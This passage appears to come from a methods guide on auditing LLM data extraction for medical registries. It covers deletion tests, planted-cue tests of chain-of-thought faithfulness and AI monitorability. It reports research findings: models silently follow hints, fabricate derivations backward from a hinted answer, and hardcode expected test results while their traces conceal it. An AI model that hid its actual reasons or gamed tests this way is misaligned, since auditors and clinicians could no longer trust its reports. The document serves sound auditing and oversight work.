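The audit record should therefore keep the raw output of every run, the voting rule and the vote count. If the database has room for only one quotation, the pipeline should choose it by a rule fixed in advance, such as the most frequent supported passage among the winning runs, and label it as one of several. If all the winning runs quote the same passage, the pipeline can record that, and the problem largely disappears. *MedNuggetizer* (2025) describes a tool that keeps more of this information. It repeatedly extracts recommendations from medical documents, groups the results, and shows users a confidence level based on the repeated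 extractions.

Voting doesn't necessarily make a pipeline stable. Potamitis and colleagues tested ten strategies, and the one that samples several lines of reasoning and votes on the answer varied most between runs when compared with the others on the same tasks. It also scored lower on average than the strategy that writes a single line of reasoning. The tests used a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and a stronger one might behave differently. To find out how stable voting is with its own model, a registry has to repeat the whole vote several times and compare the winning answers.

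If missing a finding is worse than flagging one wrongly, the registry can send a note to a reviewer whenever any run answers "yes". In the literature-screening test, keeping every record that either run had kept would have found 276 of the 316 relevant ones, compared with 261 and 262 for the separate runs. Reviewers would have had to read 548 records instead of about 500. Disagreement can also point to mistakes outside the pipeline. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), agreement among several models helped researchers find errors in the reference data they were using to score the models.

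## Testing whether the cited evidence affected the output

A pipeline can quote the same passage on every run even if the passage has no effect on the extracted value. To test for an effect, an auditor deletes the passage from the note, runs the extraction again and checks whether the value changes. The model reads the note before it writes anything, so this test works whether the quotation came before or after the value. The auditor must be able to run the model but doesn't need access to its internals. Related tests of the written reasoning delete reasoning steps or plant cues in the prompt.

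### Two scores from the ERASER benchmark

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, express the idea as two scores. Let x be the document, r the cited passage, and m(x) the probability that the model assigns, given the whole document, to the value it chose. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If "yes" has a probability of 0.95 with the full note, 0.40 without the passage and 0.90 with the passage alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the passage, and negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without it. A low sufficiency score is good because the passage alone gives almost the same prediction as the full note.

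Neither score means much without a comparison, since deleting any text can change a prediction. DeYoung and colleagues therefore tested random deletions too. On film reviews, deleting the words that one explanation method ranked highest lowered the prediction's probability by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words.

Many commercial services return only text, without probabilities. For these, an auditor can estimate m by running each version of the note about ten times at a temperature above 0 and taking the share of runs that give the stored value. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses rates similarly, testing whether a prompt edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, so a fall from nine "yes" answers to six could easily be chance, but a fall to three probably isn't.

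### When either line is enough

In the three-line note, line 1 reports liver metastases, line 2 says stage IV, and line 3 is about the father. A model that reads the note correctly would give these results, counting "not documented" as "no" for simplicity:

| Lines left in the note | Value |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | yes |
| 3 | no |

Deleting only line 1 or only line 2 doesn't change the value, so single deletions score 0 out of 2, which wrongly suggests that neither line mattered. The simplest remedy is group deletion, which removes all the supporting passages together. Here, it changes the value from "yes" to "no", so the value did depend on this evidence.

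Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit between the passages. The auditor adds the passages back one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. If line 1 comes first, it turns "no" into "yes" and line 2 adds nothing. If line 2 comes first, the reverse happens. So:

Shapley value of line 1 = (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2

Shapley value of line 2 = (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2

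Group deletion can also expose a shortcut that may go unnoticed when the quotation is valid and well supported. If the model answers "yes" whenever any line mentions advanced cancer, the answer stays "yes" after the auditor deletes lines 1 and 2. It changes only when the auditor also deletes line 3, and each line has a Shapley value of one third.

Shapley values take a lot of computation because n passages can be combined in 2ⁿ ways, over a million for 20 passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds the exact calculation feasible only for a small number of documents. Sampling some of the orders in which passages are added reduces the computation. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) concludes that single deletions are reasonable when computation is limited, but less accurate. For a registry, group deletion is probably the better compromise,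 since it needs only one more version of the note. It also avoids the problem that ten equally good passages would each get a Shapley value of only 0.1 and could all look unimportant.

### Repeated evidence in long documents and patient records

Long documents often state the same fact more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about reports, papers and slides. For about one in five questions, the document repeated a required fact in full outside the location marked as the evidence. This was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports. Claude did the annotation, and two human reviewers checked a sample and found that it had missed some copies, so the true share is probably higher.

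The researchers then gave four models six-page inputs containing both the marked evidence and a copy of it. When they masked only the marked evidence, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they also masked every known copy, 20% to 53% stayed correct. Masking only the marked evidence therefore failed to reveal the model's dependence on the fact for about half of the answers (41% to 56%). Masking random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10% of the answers. Each model answered only 25 to 32 questions, and some answers stayed correct because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

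Rejecting every value that survives a single deletion would therefore discard many correct answers, including, for one of the models, 86% of those that had a copy elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues also point out that even masking every copy doesn't show which one the model used.

Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, found a similar pattern in citations of patient data. In their system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a child's record, writes a probability for an outcome such as high blood pressure, and then lists the recorded values that support it. Removing a single cited value moved the probability by at least 0.10 for only 8% of citations in type 2 diabetes and 5% in type 1. The citations evidently mattered as a group, since removing the ten values that the model had ranked as most important moved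 the probability by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten values chosen at random.

When Palacios and colleagues kept only the cited values, the probability changed by about 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model cited about 29 values per patient with type 2 diabetes, so the input still contained much of the useful record. Palacios and colleagues report the result as a sufficiency of 0.95 because they reversed ERASER's scale so that higher scores are better. They also define comprehensiveness differently, as the share of citations that matter individually, so readers can't compare their scores directly with ERASER's.

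### Deleting concepts from medical exam questions

The finding by Bolla and colleagues that six models changed their exam answers after only 23.3% of deletions comes from removing one cited concept at a time. For each model and question, they calculated:

score = concepts whose removal changed the answer / concepts cited

The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. The score correlated at −0.466 with answer consistency, the share of ten identical runs that gave the same answer. Scores were higher on harder questions. For MiniMax-M2.5, the average rose from 0.035 on easy questions to 0.382 on hard ones, although only 23 questions were hard. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards, and that consistency is a misleading sign of faithfulness.

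Redundant evidence and random changes in answers could give correct answers lower scores even if every rationale were equally faithful. Correct answers tend to come from easy questions, which usually contain several clues to the answer. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues may remain after a deletion, in which case the answer may stay the same even if the model used the deleted text. Answers to hard questions are more likely to change even when nothing is deleted, so the test may credit their rationales for random changes.

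To correct for random changes, an auditor has to subtract the rate at which the model's answers change when the same question is repeated. If that rate were 20%, a score of 23% would leave only 3 points attributable to the deletions. Bolla and colleagues report no such control. They measured consistency at a temperature of 0.7 but don't state the temperature used in the deletion tests.

Their consistency figures still allow a rough estimate of the rate of random change. If a model gives its most common answer on 73% of runs, two runs will differ at least 27% of the time. Across the six models, the expected rate is between 12% and 22%, assuming the deletion runs also used a temperature of 0.7. At temperature 0 it would be much lower.

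Bolla and colleagues also tested paraphrases that were meant to keep every clinical detail. The table shows how often each kind of change altered the answer. The middle column is an estimate from the consistency figures.

| Model | After deleting a concept | After a plain re-run, at least | After a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% | 30% |
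| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 14% |

Random changes could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score. For GLM, OpenBioLLM and MiniMax, paraphrases changed the answer at least as often as deletions did. The other three models changed their answers clearly more often after deletions than after paraphrases, so some of the concepts they cited probably affected their answers. The paraphrases are a demanding comparison, though, because they reworded the whole question. The deletion figures in the table average 25%, slightly above the paper's headline 23.3%, a difference too small to matter here.

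In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts for a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, and three of them counted as changing the answer. Two of those three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are diagnoses that don't appear in the question as the example gives it, and Bolla and colleagues don't explain what they removed in these cases. Leaving the two diagnoses out would lower the score from 3 out of 5 to 1 out of 3. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer after one of the three paraphrases of the question, so even the remaining change may have had little to do with the deleted concept.

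The study therefore shows only that a cited concept often isn't necessary for the answer. It doesn't establish that 77% of the cited concepts were irrelevant, or even that the other 23% mattered.

### Choosing a fair control

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test without a control can mislead. The researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender was clinically irrelevant, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. It also changed 14.1% of its answers when the researchers only paraphrased a sentence, altering about the same number of words. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

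The size of the control edit matters too. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of a model's answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. Comparing the deletion of a long paragraph with a one-word edit would therefore overstate the paragraph's importance.

Subtracting the change rate of unmodified re-runs is necessary but may not be enough. Yang and colleagues compared targeted edits with plain re-runs in 24 cases, and in 14 of them the edit had a larger effect than random variation. Twelve of those 14 effects no longer stood out when the researchers compared them with paraphrases of matched length. For a deletion test, the closest equivalent to a matched paraphrase is deleting an irrelevant passage of the same length from the same note. If the service returns probabilities, comparing them can detect much smaller effects than counting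 changed answers.

### Edited notes that read unnaturally

Deleting words can leave a note unlike anything a doctor would write. Removing the word "metastases" from line 1 leaves "CT shows multiple liver lesions consistent with", and the extracted value might change because the sentence is broken. Deleting whole sentences avoids this. Inserting brackets or a notice such as "[removed]" is also risky, because the insertion, rather than the missing evidence, may change the output.

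Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, measured that reaction on an extraction task. Andrew asked Mistral Small 3.2 to extract the order of a diagnosis and the start of treatment from synthetic clinical notes, with the option to decline. The model answered for 58.9% of 579 notes. When Andrew added the sentence "The temporal cue needed to determine the relation was omitted" to those notes without removing anything, the model answered for none of them. If a deletion test includes a notice like this, an auditor could attribute the whole effect to the missing text even if the notice caused it.

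Andrew also had a language model rewrite notes to remove the evidence without indicating that anything was missing, and made similar rewrites that kept it. The share of notes answered fell from 75.6% to 27.7% without the evidence, but hardly changed in the rewrites that kept it, from 72.3% to 72.1%. This suggests that the missing evidence caused most of the fall. The selection of notes exaggerates the fall, because the same Mistral model had checked the rewrites and this comparison includes only those from which it couldn't recover the order.

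Andrew had trained a small classifier to decline when evidence was missing. After silent removal of the evidence, it still answered all 81 of its notes, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. An auditor should therefore count any change of value, since a model that has lost its evidence may return a different wrong value instead of "not documented".

A system can even score high by detecting that text has been edited. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a component that detects edited documents and changes the system's predictions only for those. On clinical trial reports from ERASER, adding this component raised comprehensiveness for randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2. A registry should therefore be wary of making these scores a target in a vendor's contract.

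Replacing a passage keeps the note's length and structure, but the replacement has to be neutral. "CT performed on Monday" removes the finding from line 1, whereas "CT shows a normal liver" adds evidence against metastases and contradicts line 2. Palacios and colleagues made the same choice in another experiment, marking withheld test results as unknown instead of normal. Substituting an opposite finding can still be a useful separate test of whether the model uses that line at all.

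### A protocol for auditors

An auditor can combine these precautions as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of about 100 records with quotations. Use the model snapshot, prompt and settings from the audit record.
2. Have a person mark every passage in each note that supports the stored value. A model can suggest passages in long records, but the person should check them, since Yuan and colleagues' automatic search found only about half of the pages with copies.
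3. Make three edited versions of each note: one without the cited passage, one without any supporting passage, and one with only the cited passage.
4. Make two control versions. Each should omit as much irrelevant text as one of the two deletions removed. If the note is too short for this, use neutral replacements or rely on unmodified re-runs.
5. Delete whole sentences and leave no notice. Have someone read a sample of the edited notes to look for broken text and leftover evidence.
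6. Run the original and the five other versions ten times each, in mixed order, so that a change in the service doesn't look like an effect of the edit. For 100 notes this takes 6,000 runs. If the pipeline uses temperature 0, repeats add little, so test more notes with one run per version.
7. For each deletion, calculate the share of runs that give the stored value and subtract it from the share for the matching control. Average the differences over all the notes, and get a confidence interval by resampling whole notes.

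For example, the stored value might appear in 90% of runs for both controls, 85% of runs without the cited passage and 10% of runs without any supporting evidence. The effect is then 5 percentage points for the cited passage and 80 for the evidence as a whole. The version with only the cited passage shows whether that passage could have produced the value by itself.

For a single note, the results could mean the following:

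| Without the cited passage | Without any support | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Value changes | Value changes | The cited passage affected the value |
| Value stays | Value changes | The value depended on the evidence, but other passages were enough without the cited one |
| Value stays | Value stays | Something else produced the value, or the annotator missed a supporting passage |
| Value changes | Value stays | The output is probably unstable, so the note needs more runs |

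*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns that a change in output doesn't by itself show that the explanation was faithful. If deleting line 1 changes the value, the line mattered, but the model may have reacted only to the word "metastases" rather than to the scan finding that a free-text rationale describes.

Reviewers should start with the notes whose extracted value stays the same after all the supporting evidence is deleted. In the three-line note, the reviewer would see that only the line about the father remains, then delete that line too to find out whether it caused the "yes".

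The auditor can't test "not documented" in the same way, because there is no passage to delete. Instead, the auditor can insert a sentence such as line 2 and check whether the value becomes "yes". This shows whether the pipeline responds to evidence when it is present, but not why it returned "not documented" for the original note.

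## Testing whether the written reasoning reflects the computation

Deleting a passage shows whether that passage affected the value. A reasoning trace contains more than passages, though. It gives a series of steps that supposedly led to the value, and an auditor who wants to rely on them has to test the steps as well. Take this invented trace for the three-line note:

> Line 1 reports liver lesions consistent with metastases. Under the coding rules, "consistent with" counts as involvement. Line 2 gives stage IV, which means distant spread. Line 3 is about the father, so it doesn't count. The value is yes.

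All of this is true of the note, but line 3 may still have decided the value before the model wrote its first step.

### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a trace explains an answer only if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How the trace above could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step matters to the answer | Reversing the step about line 1 leaves the value at "yes" |
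| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the written reasoning | The model would answer "yes" whatever the trace contained |
| Completeness | The trace includes every cause that was critical to the answer | Line 3 pushed the model towards "yes" |
| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards, such as logic or the coding rules | The trace counts the father's cancer as the patient's |

Completeness doesn't require a list of every internal operation, only of the causes that made a critical difference.

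Causal relevance is hard to test when a model has several routes to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. The three-line note has the same problem, since line 2 alone is enough for a "yes". An answer may also change only because the edited trace is unlike anything the model would write.

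Soundness doesn't fit well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. An auditor should assess soundness separately.

Many researchers assume that a model's reasoning trace accurately describes its computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mention chain-of-thought in their abstracts. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument relied on this assumption. The share was 14 of 35 in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance. These samples are small, so the true share in medicine could be anywhere from about a quarter to over half. GPT-4o also read selected excerpts instead of whole papers. The monthly figures showed no decline, although evidence against the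 assumption had been accumulating since 2023.

### Planting a cue

Much of that evidence comes from one kind of test. A researcher adds a cue to the prompt that points to a particular answer, checks whether the model switches to that answer, and then reads the trace to see if it mentions the cue. This test is useful because the researcher planted the cue and so knows one cause of the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They prompted GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often chose that position on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern but argued in detail for the wrong answers.

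In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used six types of cue to test models trained to reason at length. When a cue changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

These rates depend heavily on the test setup. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of cue on 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question without a cue and then with a cue that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. If it switched to that option, a judge model decided whether the trace acknowledged relying on the cue. DeepSeek-R1's trace now did so in 74.8% of cases. Compared with the earlier test, Young's cues were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the hosted model may have changed. Across the 12 models, the rate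 ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to model size.

The type of cue and the method of judging made a large difference:

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keyword rules backed by three other judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
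| Metadata in the prompt contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took the answer from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword rules accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Traces that mention a cue but give something else as the reason for the answer probably explain most of the gap in that row.

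Young's lowest figure may also be too low. He counted every switch to the planted option as an effect of the cue, without repeating the original questions to see how often models switch by chance. The sixth cue, which moved the planted option to first place, produced a switch in only 186 of 5,976 runs, so chance switches are probably no more common than that. But the cue about an earlier conversation produced only 650 switches. If 186 of those happened by chance, the cue didn't cause them, and their traces could accurately omit it. The acknowledgement rate for the rest could be close to 50%.

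Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the cue. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short final answer may have no room for it. Either way, a registry that stores only the visible rationale would lose most of these mentions.

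### Three commercial models on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Afolabi and colleagues had models give up to five reasoning steps per question, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer. They describe this as removing a reasoning step, but they edited the question and left the reasoning alone, so the test has the same weakness as deleting single passages from a note. In their example, they redact "recurrent bacterial infections" from the description of a baby, but the next sentence still mentions his bacterial infections. They also don't report repeating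 the unedited questions, so some of the changes may be random.

They also conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but their figures don't support this. For ChatGPT-5, a removal corrected a wrong answer 31% of the time and spoiled a right one 5% of the time. But the model had originally got only eight questions wrong and 92 right, so removals spoiled almost twice as many answers as they corrected. Average accuracy fell for all three models.

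The experiment with hints is more convincing. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning followed by an answer. Correct hints raised accuracy to 99% or 100%. The table shows what happened with wrong ones:

| | Claude 4.1 Opus | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 20% | 26% | 13% |
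| Chose the hinted option | 80% | 74% | 85% |
| Explanation acknowledged the hint | 51% | 0% | 0% |

Claude chose the hinted option in about 80% of cases, whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, Claude never mentioned it.

A model may reasonably treat a line that states the correct answer as information from the person asking, so these results don't show that it can't reason about medicine. But anyone who read only the explanations from ChatGPT-5 or Gemini would not have known there was a hint. The acknowledgement rates come from keyword rules, which can miss a subtle mention, and they cover only the short explanations that the models returned. Given Young's results, any hidden reasoning may have mentioned the hints more often.

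A third experiment repeated Turpin and colleagues' method of making B the correct option in every example. When B was wrong, the models chose it in only 1% or 2% of cases, and no explanation mentioned the pattern. This result can't show whether the explanations were faithful, because the pattern had almost no effect for the models to acknowledge.

Finally, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians preferred ChatGPT-5 on most measures, while the laypeople rated the three models about equally. The physicians noticed silently corrected errors in at most 3.3% of any model's responses, but they could notice only errors visible in the text.

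*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no other clinical study that tests reasoning by removing parts of it, and none that traces causes through a model's internal representations. Nearly all other evidence on such tests comes from outside medicine.

### When silence about a cue is only an omission

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) wrote *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* partly in reply to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper. They repeated the planted-cue test on three small open-weight models and confirmed the basic finding. At least 80% of the traces that accompanied a changed answer didn't mention the cue. But they dispute the conclusion that these traces were unfaithful. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and a trace has to compress it into a few sentences. A trace that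 leaves out the cue is incomplete, but the steps it does contain may still have affected the answer.

They support this with four kinds of test. The simplest replaces the whole trace with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the trace contributed something and passes. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces that had failed the cue test passed this one, and up to 60% did for one small model. In a follow-up with two larger models, the highest pass rate was 72%. But when the cue was an answer key in the metadata, nearly all the larger models' traces failed this test too, except for one model on one dataset.

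Another test makes the model unlearn a step of its reasoning. The researchers train the model further so that it becomes less likely to produce the content of that step, while constraining its other behaviour to stay roughly the same. Then they ask the question again and have the model answer without a reasoning trace. If the answer changes, the model was relying on what the step contained. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way had a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

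This standard is generous because one step is enough for the whole trace to pass. The model also answers without a trace, so the test can show that it relies on stored knowledge but not that it relies on the written words. This limits the test's use for extraction. A model could unlearn that "consistent with" counts as involvement, but this patient's liver lesions are a fact from the note, so the model has little to unlearn.

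The researchers also sampled 128 answers to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention the cue. With the professor cue, this probability rose to about 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It hardly rose with the metadata cue or with black squares marking the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting and the flat results as a sign that some cues lead to real unfaithfulness.

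The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trace mentions the cue with probability p, the chance of at least one mention in k traces is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a single trace mentions the cause with probability p = 13%, the chance that at least one of k = 16 independent traces mentions it is already 89%. If p is close to zero, that chance barely rises as k grows. Different base rates could therefore explain both the steep rise and the nearly flat line. The single-trace rate is the relevant one for an auditor who has only one stored trace. Sampling is still useful in an investigation, because 16 new runs on a suspicious case may reveal a cause that the stored trace left out.

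### Following a cue's influence through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava's most persuasive evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect that a cue has through the trace from the effect that it has directly. Let x be the prompt without the cue and xₕ the prompt with it. Let c and cₕ be the traces that the model wrote for these two prompts, and p the probability of the answer that the cue suggests. The researchers mix prompts and traces and average over many questions:

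direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the cue's direct effect, researchers add the cue but keep the trace that the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the cue but keep the trace that the model wrote when the cue was present.

With the professor cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. A trace can carry the cue's influence by giving reasons for the professor's answer or against the alternatives. With the metadata cue, the direct effect was generally larger, which is consistent with the model taking the answer from the metadata and then writing a justification. In one larger model, Qwen3-32B, the traces instead made the answer in the metadata slightly less likely.

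The evidence has some weaknesses. The judge model's labels for whether a trace mentioned the cue matched the researchers' own 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The findings held when the researchers repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on traces without any words from the cue. Most of the models were small, and the questions were mainly school science and general knowledge.

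In the current version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that tests with planted cues can overstate unfaithfulness, but they maintain that any notable amount of it is dangerous. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither claims that traces are always faithful or always useless, and both recommend testing them with other methods.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a cue missing from the trace doesn't prove the model made up the steps it wrote, so the omission is no reason for an auditor to discard the whole trace. Their argument is less reassuring about the extracted value. If a trace argues for "no" because the prompt contained an old entry of "no", the argument may have influenced the model's answer, but a reader still can't see that it came from the old entry.

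### Measuring how much information passes through the trace

All these tests depend on a cue that someone thought of in advance. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to avoid this by measuring how information gets from the prompt (P) to the answer (A). In a faithful trace (C), they argue, it should pass through the trace instead of going around it. This gives three requirements:

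- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who reads only the trace would have little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

To measure sufficiency, they give the trace to a separate model and calculate that model's uncertainty about the answer. For the other two, they use two methods. The first blocks the original model's access to either the prompt or the trace while it produces the answer, then calculates how far the probabilities move. The second uses gradients, which show how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token's internal representation. If most of that sensitivity is to tokens in the trace, the answer depends mainly on the trace.

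Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, using difficult science questions with hints. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, compared with 54.3% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The uncertainty and gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order, but the necessity measure that blocks access to the trace reversed it, with a statistically significant difference.

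This validation is weak because, with only two models, a useless measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly. It also compared the measure against whether models mention hints, a standard that Zaman and Srivastava reject. Jia and colleagues report that the completeness measure that blocks access to the prompt becomes unreliable when the model is nearly certain of its answer. This would affect extraction, because the model will often be nearly certain when a note states the diagnosis outright.

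A registry would also have to cut the last sentence from each trace. If a trace ends with "The value is yes", anyone can predict the value from that sentence alone, however little the earlier steps contributed.

The same paper contains some evidence that training affects what traces disclose. The researchers trained small models to repair faulty code and rewarded them for passing visible tests. Many learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected results. After ordinary training, the traces almost never mentioned this. When the researchers changed the training so that the model learned mainly through its trace, the cheating continued but the traces mentioned it much more often. Auditors therefore can't assume that one model's acknowledgement rate will hold for its successor.

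### What the inside of a model can reveal

The clearest example of an explanation that doesn't match the computation is a simple sum. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used an attribution graph, which maps how internal features contribute to other features and to the answer. The model combined features that perform addition with others that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

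The explanation describes a valid method that leads to the right answer, but it does not mention the lookup features. Barez and colleagues consider such an explanation incomplete but not false, and they note that no one can detect the omission without access to the model's internals.

Other mismatches can be seen in the trace itself. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct length, 13, without comment. The answer is right, but it can't have come from the steps as written. In a registry, the equivalent would be a trace that lists a tumour as stage II and later records distant spread. Programs that check structured steps can catch this kind of fault.

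Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which the model invented its working. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included the value 0.8, but analysis of its internal computation showed that it had chosen that value by working backwards from 4. An extraction model would be doing the equivalent if it started from an existing entry and looked for a finding to match it.

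Zaman and Srivastava looked for traces of the professor cue inside their small models by converting the model's intermediate state at each point in the text into the words it would favour at that stage. Words such as "professor" ranked near the top in places, often at the start of a new step or after "however", although the written trace never used them. This shows that the cue was active while the model wrote, but the mediation analysis is needed to show that it changed the answer.

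Internal methods require the model's weights and specialist staff, and the detailed ones are difficult to apply to large models. They could be worth the effort when an institution that runs its own model wants to explain one serious, recurring error, but they are impractical for checking every entry in a registry.

### Values that need no written reasoning

Written steps are most likely to matter when a problem is too hard to solve without them. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that on such problems the steps are part of the computation, because the model has to use what it has written to reach an answer. They accept that this may be true of some tasks and recommend testing each task separately.

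Language models need written steps for fewer and fewer problems. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one test, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

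Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning trace contains. The researchers expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

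A person can read the three-line note and fill in the field in a few seconds. A current model almost certainly doesn't need a trace to do the same, so an auditor should assume that any trace it writes may have had no effect on the value. This assumption is less safe for a field that combines measurements from several notes, or for a small model. Built-in reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's scores considerably in Wu and colleagues' study of clinical text, which suggests that the reasoning affected the model's answers.

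### From exam questions to registry fields

Most of the experiments above used multiple-choice questions, and their percentages probably won't carry over to extraction. A model answering exam questions relies largely on what it learned in training, and a confident hint may outweigh knowledge it is unsure of. In extraction, the evidence is in the document, so a wrong hint should have less effect when a note states "stage IV colon cancer" than when it calls a lesion "suspicious".

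The method still applies to extraction, where more realistic cues are available than a Stanford professor's suggested answer. A pipeline's prompt may contain the value already in the database, a billing code, or the result of an earlier run. Each of these suggests an answer much as the metadata and earlier-conversation cues do. Some are also legitimate evidence. A registrar's earlier entry is often correct, so a model isn't necessarily making a mistake by giving it some weight. The trace is at fault if it attributes the value to the note when the earlier entry determined it.

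### A test with a pre-filled value

A registry can test for this by adding a wrong entry to the prompt and counting how often the model adopts it and how often the trace admits it:

1. Choose notes that experts have already labelled. Include some with explicit evidence and some that are ambiguous, and report the two groups separately.
2. Run each note through the pipeline without a pre-filled entry and save the value.
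3. Pick a wrong value at random from those the field allows. It must differ from both the experts' value and the model's own.
4. Make a cued prompt with a line such as "Current registry entry for metastatic disease at diagnosis: no". Make a control prompt with the same kind of line in the same place, but about an unrelated field, such as county of residence.
5. Run both prompts once per note, in mixed order, with the production settings. Use a separate copy of the database so that no planted value ends up in the registry.
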